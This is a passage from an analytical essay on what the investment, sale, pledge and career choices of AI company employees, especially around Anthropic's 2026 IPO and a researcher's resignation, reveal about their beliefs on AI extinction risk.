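The argument from personal stakes is much stronger where results are quick and clear. A cook who eats his own soup knows immediately whether it is too salty. Kahneman and Klein point out that professionals are often skilled at some parts of their work and not at others. Auditors, for example, may be good at checking unpaid invoices and poor at spotting fraud. An adviser who has filled in his own tax return for twenty years has probably learned something useful about taxes, because the tax office corrects his mistakes, but he may have learned very little from owning active funds for just as long about whether they are worth their fees.

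## What AI company employees' personal choices show about their judgement

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. He wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that he left two months before his equity (shares, or rights to shares, in the company) would have vested, meaning he had not stayed long enough to keep it.

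Commentators took the money Jacob Coxon gave up as a reason to believe him. NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat* argued that a warning is harder to dismiss when "someone gives up real money" to make it. Kanchwala (2026), in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, also treated the loss as a sign of how serious his concerns were.

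Other writers doubt such warnings because of how the people giving them behave. The psychologist Paul Bloom met a computer science professor who put the chance of human extinction within about ten years at 99%. When Bloom asked whether he was saving for retirement or his children's education, the professor dodged the question. Bloom suspected that the professor's views had no effect on how he lived. *You can't really bet on doom*, an essay that retells the story, adds that the economists Bryan Caplan and Tyler Cowen often challenge people with such views to bet money on them.

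All these examples concern people who warn about AI. The closest parallel to trusting an adviser because he owns the fund he recommends would be believing that AI is safe because the people who build it keep their shares.

### What an AI researcher has to believe

Not everyone at Anthropic thinks the work is safe. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), replied publicly that Coxon was right. According to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, though he said current models posed no such threat.

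According to Coxon, such people stay because they expect no other company to act responsibly, so they think theirs must develop the technology first. An adviser who sells active funds with a clear conscience has to believe that the funds are worth their fees. An AI researcher can have a clear conscience if she thinks the technology is safe, or if she thinks it is dangerous but that her company will handle it better than its rivals would. Her pay could influence either belief. The belief about rivals is especially hard to check, because nobody can see what would have happened if her company had not developed the technology.

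Qureshi describes off-the-record interviews in which researchers at leading AI companies acknowledged the risks but kept building, for several reasons. A smaller group didn't mind whether humans or AIs ran the future, or even preferred AIs. Someone in that group could sincerely call the technology good while meaning something most people would reject.

### Shares that arrive as pay

NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's 5,300 employees held an estimated $232 billion in equity after the company went public on November 19, 2026. That is an average of about $44 million each, or less for the other employees if the total includes the seven co-founders, who each hold more than $20 billion. The equity is very unevenly spread. Reuters' *Anthropic's record $81-bn IPO to mint thousands of millionaires* cites one firm's estimate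 that about 2,800 current and former employees could hold at least $1 million in vested equity, and another firm's estimate that 598 people other than the founders would hold at least $100 million. Reuters could not verify either figure.

An AI company employee's shares are weaker evidence of her judgement than an adviser's own fund purchases, because the adviser could have put the money elsewhere, while the employee gets shares for doing her job, whatever she thinks of AI safety. In 2024 Anthropic advertised a post that involved managing calendars and expense claims, and described equity as "a major component of the total compensation". The employee's only real choice is whether to sell, and for years she could seldom do that.

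Before Anthropic went public, employees could sell shares when the company arranged a sale for them. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* gives the terms of one such sale in 2025, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic kicks off share sale for staffers of up to US$6 billion* gives those of another in early 2026. Since the company went public, employees have had to follow a timetable for selling, which Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* describes.

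| Opportunity to sell | Who could sell | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 buyback | Current and former staff with at least two years' service | 20% of their shares, up to $2 million |
| Early 2026 sale | Current and former staff with at least a year's service | $5–6 billion available in total |
| First day of public trading | Employees other than founders | 10% of their holdings |
| After the 2026 annual results | The same | Up to another 35% |
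| Later | Most employees | Sales scheduled in advance |

Someone with $20 million in shares in 2025 had to keep at least $18 million worth, so her large holding was no evidence of what she believed.

The 2026 sale is more informative. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* reports that the sale closed in April, with about $4.66 billion of shares sold at $25.91 each. If this was the sale that Bloomberg described, employees sold less than buyers were willing to buy. That suggests many of them expected the company to grow, and they were right. Shares sold for $1 million in April would have been worth about $3.2 million at November's offering price of $83.

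But a sale isn't good evidence of alarm either. An employee may want to buy a house, or may not want her salary and her savings to depend on the same company. Future sales will be even harder to interpret because the scheduling rule will require most employees to set the number of shares, the price and the date in advance, and many will have to wait 60 days between making the plan and selling. A researcher who sells the day after a frightening accident will probably have decided to sell two months earlier.

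### Why an employee who fears extinction may keep her shares

Let *p* be an employee's estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone before she can use her savings. She can sell her shares now for *S* and put the money in the bank, or keep them and expect them to be worth *V* if humanity survives. If it doesn't, neither choice is worth anything to her. Leaving aside bank interest and her dislike of risk, she does better to keep the shares when

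$$(1-p)\,V > (1-p)\,S.$$

The chance of extinction, *p*, cancels out as long as it is less than 1, so an employee who puts it at 1% and one who puts it at 50% should both keep their shares if *V* is greater than *S*. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a post on the blog thezvi, makes the same point about investors choosing between Anthropic's shares and its bonds. If AI kills everyone, "the stock and the bond perform identically".

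An employee's equity is weaker evidence of her beliefs than an adviser's investment in a fund is of his, mainly because selling her shares wouldn't protect her from a catastrophe. An adviser who expects a fund to do badly can avoid the loss by not owning it. An employee who expected a catastrophe very soon could still sell her shares and spend the money beforehand, so keeping a large holding that she was free to sell is slight evidence that she doesn't expect one that soon.

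A share price also leaves out harm that the company doesn't pay for. If AI put millions of people out of work, the company that made it might earn more. Dagens PS's *AI-experten sparar inte till pensionen* reports that Adam Gleave, who runs the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, keeps about half of his investments in broad index funds. He has also bought shares in companies that stand to gain from AI, such as the chipmaker Micron, partly because he fears he may not be able to earn a living by working.

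Employees' decisions to keep or sell their equity are better evidence of what they believe about accidents that would hurt the company itself, through lawsuits, a government ban or a loss of customers. An employee who expected such an accident within months would have good reason to sell her shares if she were free to. If she kept them, she probably thought the accident was unlikely or that the share price already reflected the risk.

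People sometimes make a broader argument, unrelated to shares, that AI researchers wouldn't build something they thought might destroy the world, because they and their families live in it too. This counts against the idea that they expect certain disaster and could prevent it by quitting, but it is much weaker evidence that they think the risk is acceptable for everyone else.

Suppose a researcher's work raises the chance of human extinction by one in a million. Her own risk of death rises by the same amount, which many people would accept for far less than Anthropic's staff earn. But across eight billion people, that increase amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. She receives all her pay but bears only a tiny part of the risk. If she also thinks someone else would take her place, she may conclude that quitting wouldn't make even her own family safer.

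### Leaving before equity vests

Coxon's resignation is stronger evidence than a shareholding because he gave up equity he could have received by waiting. He had worked at Anthropic for four months, and he told Mills that equity began to vest after six. Mills does not say how much the equity was worth, but notes that researchers who had resigned over safety elsewhere left after years of work, presumably after their shares had vested.

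His choice makes it much less likely that the warning was a stunt to raise Anthropic's value. He said, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer and Anthropic's main rival, which may have made the loss easier to bear. That stake could also have given him a reason to attack Anthropic, but he accused both companies of gambling with people's lives and suggested a temporary ban on improving AI models, which would probably have hurt OpenAI too.

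Resigning also brought Coxon attention, and his announcement got more than 115 million views. There is no particular sign that he valued influence more than money, as some people do, and he weakened his own story at least once by telling Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors.

Coxon's sacrifice is evidence that he is sincere, but not of how likely extinction is. Employees can be sincere but wrong, whether they keep their shares and believe AI is safe or give them up and believe it is deadly. Coxon spent three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, so he knows a lot about how these systems work. But nobody has had the chance to learn from repeated cases whether a future system will escape human control. He told the Wall Street Journal that things "could be out of control already" by the end of 2027. Because he said only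 that they could be, he wouldn't be shown wrong if things were still under control then.

He is a better witness to what his colleagues think. He says that senior people who speak moderately to the press express fear in private, and he was in a position to hear them. Two current Anthropic employees publicly confirmed some of his claims, according to Fortune (2026).

If the most worried employees quit, those who stay will on average be more comfortable with the work, even if none of them has changed her mind.

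### Warnings from people who stay

People seldom say things that could cost them money unless they believe them. A *statement against financial interest* therefore deserves more trust than one that helps the speaker. Hubinger's reply to Coxon looks like a good example, because he wrote that his employer's technology might kill everyone when the company was about to sell shares to the public.

But he may not have been speaking against his interest. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many people read the post as either a blunder or deliberate fear marketing. An AI system that could threaten humanity must be extremely powerful, and investors may want to own part of a company that can build one. According to Mint, investors asked for several times as many shares as were on sale, despite the warnings.

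Saying that AI is dangerously powerful might help to sell it, but another part of Hubinger's post is harder to explain as marketing. He wrote that Anthropic was "trying its best" but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and was not clearly on track to have one. Anthropic presents itself as the company most concerned with safety, so he was admitting a weakness in the area it is known for.

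Hubinger's admission is good evidence that he believes the danger is real. It is weaker evidence that his pay hasn't influenced his judgement, because he agreed that Anthropic should go on building anyway, and that is the belief that most helps his employer.

The warnings in Anthropic's prospectus, the document it gave investors, deserve less weight. The company wrote that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to society" if people did not develop it responsibly. Companies routinely list everything that might go wrong, since investors can sue a company over risks it hid. But thezvi thought the document played down the danger.

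More than 1,100 AI company employees had also signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* when it appeared in July 2026. So many signatures make it unlikely that only people who quit are worried. But the large number also makes signing less risky for each person, because a company can't easily punish hundreds of its staff. Vesting rules didn't stop anyone from signing, but fear of a manager's reaction may have, so we can't assume that those who didn't sign were content.

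A signature would mean more if the signer asked her own company to slow down alone. If every company slowed down together, hers would lose some growth but wouldn't fall behind its rivals. On thezvi's reading of its filing, Anthropic was willing to let outside evaluators work inside the company, but would slow down only if the rest of the industry did.

### Giving equity away

Anthropic's co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offering price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. About half of the company's employees take part in a programme that matches their gifts of shares, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*. Anthropic adds three shares for each one given by longer-serving employees and one for each given by newer employees. TechCrunch estimated that employees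 had pledged about $23 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*. That would be roughly a tenth of the equity NPR attributes to them.

Employees who made these pledges are less likely to be working in AI only to get rich, because they chose whether to take part and the sums are large. But they have not yet handed over most of the money. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027, and the eventual total depends on whether they keep their promises. Those who pledge also get something in return. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of employee shares that carry votes on certain limited matters but no money, and thezvi reports that employees receive them almost entirely in proportion to what they have pledged.

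A pledge also doesn't remove the donor's interest in the share price. Suppose an employee pledges 10,000 shares and the company adds 30,000. Every $1 rise in the share price then means another $40,000 for the charities she cares about. If she expects that money to save lives, she may want Anthropic to succeed even more than a selfish colleague does. She may also find it harder to accept that a profitable model should be held back, since a delay would seem to hurt the people she hopes to help.

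The same applies to Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, early investors in Anthropic who moved their stake into a nonprofit to avoid profiting personally. They no longer have a personal financial reason to overlook the company's faults, but they may still have a charitable reason, because the nonprofit would have more to give if the stake rose in value.

### Using the company's own models

Anthropic's researchers use its AI tools in their work. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, concluded in November 2026 that the company's AI capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before. NPR reports that researchers attribute most of the speed-up to these tools.

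Employees who privately thought the models were useless would be unlikely to get such results from them. But an employee pays nothing to use the models, which her employer supplies and presumably expects her to use, much as fund companies fill their staff's retirement plans with their own funds. Employees are also using today's models, while the warnings are mostly about later ones. Coxon and Hubinger both said that current models could not wipe out humanity, so either of them could work with Claude all day without contradicting himself.

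We would learn more from what employees refuse to let the models do. If an engineer lets Claude write her code but never lets it make unchecked changes to a live system, she trusts its skill more than its reliability.

### Retirement savings and children

Mint's *If AI could end humanity, why save for retirement?* summarises Business Insider's interviews with six AI safety experts about their finances. None of them worked for a major AI developer at the time, though Andreas Kirsch used to work at Google DeepMind. The interviews are still useful here because we can compare the experts' predictions with how they handle their own money.

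| Expert | Estimated risk from AI | Retirement saving |
|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.9% chance of extinction within a century, unless humanity changes course | Still saves |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | About 70% chance of catastrophe or extinction in his lifetime | Still plans for retirement |
| Nate Soares | More than 50% chance of extinction within ten years | Stopped about ten years ago |
| David Krueger | More than 50% chance of extinction, perhaps within five years | Spends no time planning for it |
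| Adam Gleave | 15% chance of catastrophe or extinction over several decades | Saves more than before |
| Andreas Kirsch | Extinction possible; a disaster on the scale of Covid-19 quite likely within five years | No change |

Yampolskiy, the most pessimistic of the six, still saves, and explained that he would rather not be poor if humanity does survive. One of the less pessimistic saves more because of AI. As with the shares, the money matters only if someone is alive to spend it, so even a very small chance of survival can justify saving.

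People can have different reasons for not saving for retirement. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, stopped because he doubts that humanity has a long-term future. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, told Marketplace in *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* (2023) that he was not paying into his retirement account because he wanted money he could get quickly in a disaster. Elon Musk thinks retirement saving will become pointless because AI will make everyone rich, according to Mint's *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement*. We therefore can't tell just from an AI employee's lack of a pension whether she expects AI to make everyone rich or humanity to go extinct.

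A bet is not much better evidence of what someone believes. Caplan has one with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI pessimist. Yudkowsky received $100 and must repay $200, adjusted for inflation, in 2030 if humanity survives. Over thirteen years, that is interest of about 5.5% a year above inflation. Anyone who would otherwise borrow at a higher rate could accept those terms without expecting the world to end.

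Habit and convention also affect personal choices. *You can't really bet on doom* points out that people with a fatal illness change their everyday spending surprisingly little. Someone who cashes in his pension to build a bunker also risks looking like a crank, which would make it harder to persuade a government to take him seriously. So Bloom's professor may have believed his 99% estimate even though he had a pension.

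Decisions about children are more consequential and harder to reverse, but people make them for many reasons. An employee who thinks there is a 10% chance of extinction also thinks there is a 90% chance that her child will grow up, so she could reasonably have one. Krueger decided not to have children, according to Dagens PS. He also turned down lucrative jobs in the AI industry because of his concerns. This is clearer evidence, because it cost him money and people have fewer other reasons to turn down such jobs.

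Many AI employees may have no considered plan for their own future. According to openparliament.ca, the computer scientist David Duvenaud told Canadian legislators that he had asked staff at AI companies about a future in which they don't have jobs. Some expected to be clicking "accept suggestion" all day, and others looked forward to a holiday. "No one has really thought this through," he said. If he is right, their personal plans are a poor guide to what they believe about AI.

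### Beliefs that came before the money

The best argument for trusting AI employees' judgement is that some of them were worried about AI before they had any shares, so equity can't have created their concern. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told NPR that many people went to Anthropic because "safety was the guiding light". Equity could still have influenced what these employees did about their concern, for example by making them more willing to believe that the responsible course was to build the technology themselves.

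The date an employee joined also matters. Options that Anthropic had granted by the end of 2023 let employees buy shares for an average of 52 cents each, and few of them can have expected those shares to sell for $83. A researcher who came in 2021 because she feared careless AI is more likely to be an independent believer than one who came in 2026, when everyone knew the company might soon go public. But Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 by September 2026, so at least four fifths of its staff had joined, or rejoined, in the previous 21 months.

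A letter or blog post written at the time is better evidence than a later recollection. In 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan recalled that he and Dario Amodei, now the chief executive, spent a car journey as doctoral students discussing which charities could do the most good. The story fits their later pledges, but Anthropic was already worth billions when Kaplan told it.

Unlike the Canadian dealers' records, Anthropic's filing gives only totals for the whole staff, so nobody can use it to match what a particular employee said about safety with what she sold or kept. No public record seems to follow the same employees' views before, during and after their time at the company.

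Even such a record would be harder to interpret than that of former advisers, who kept buying active funds after they left the industry. An adviser's commissions stop when he leaves, but an AI researcher can keep her vested shares, as Coxon kept his OpenAI shares. To learn what she thinks once the company's success no longer affects her wealth, someone would have to ask her again after she sold the shares.

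Employees may also face decisions in which safety clearly costs them money. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could together override the trust that appoints most of Anthropic's board, for instance in a dispute over whether to hold back a powerful model for a few more months of testing. If employees backed the delay while still waiting to sell most of their shares, that would be better evidence that they put safety before the share price than anything they have done with their pensions.
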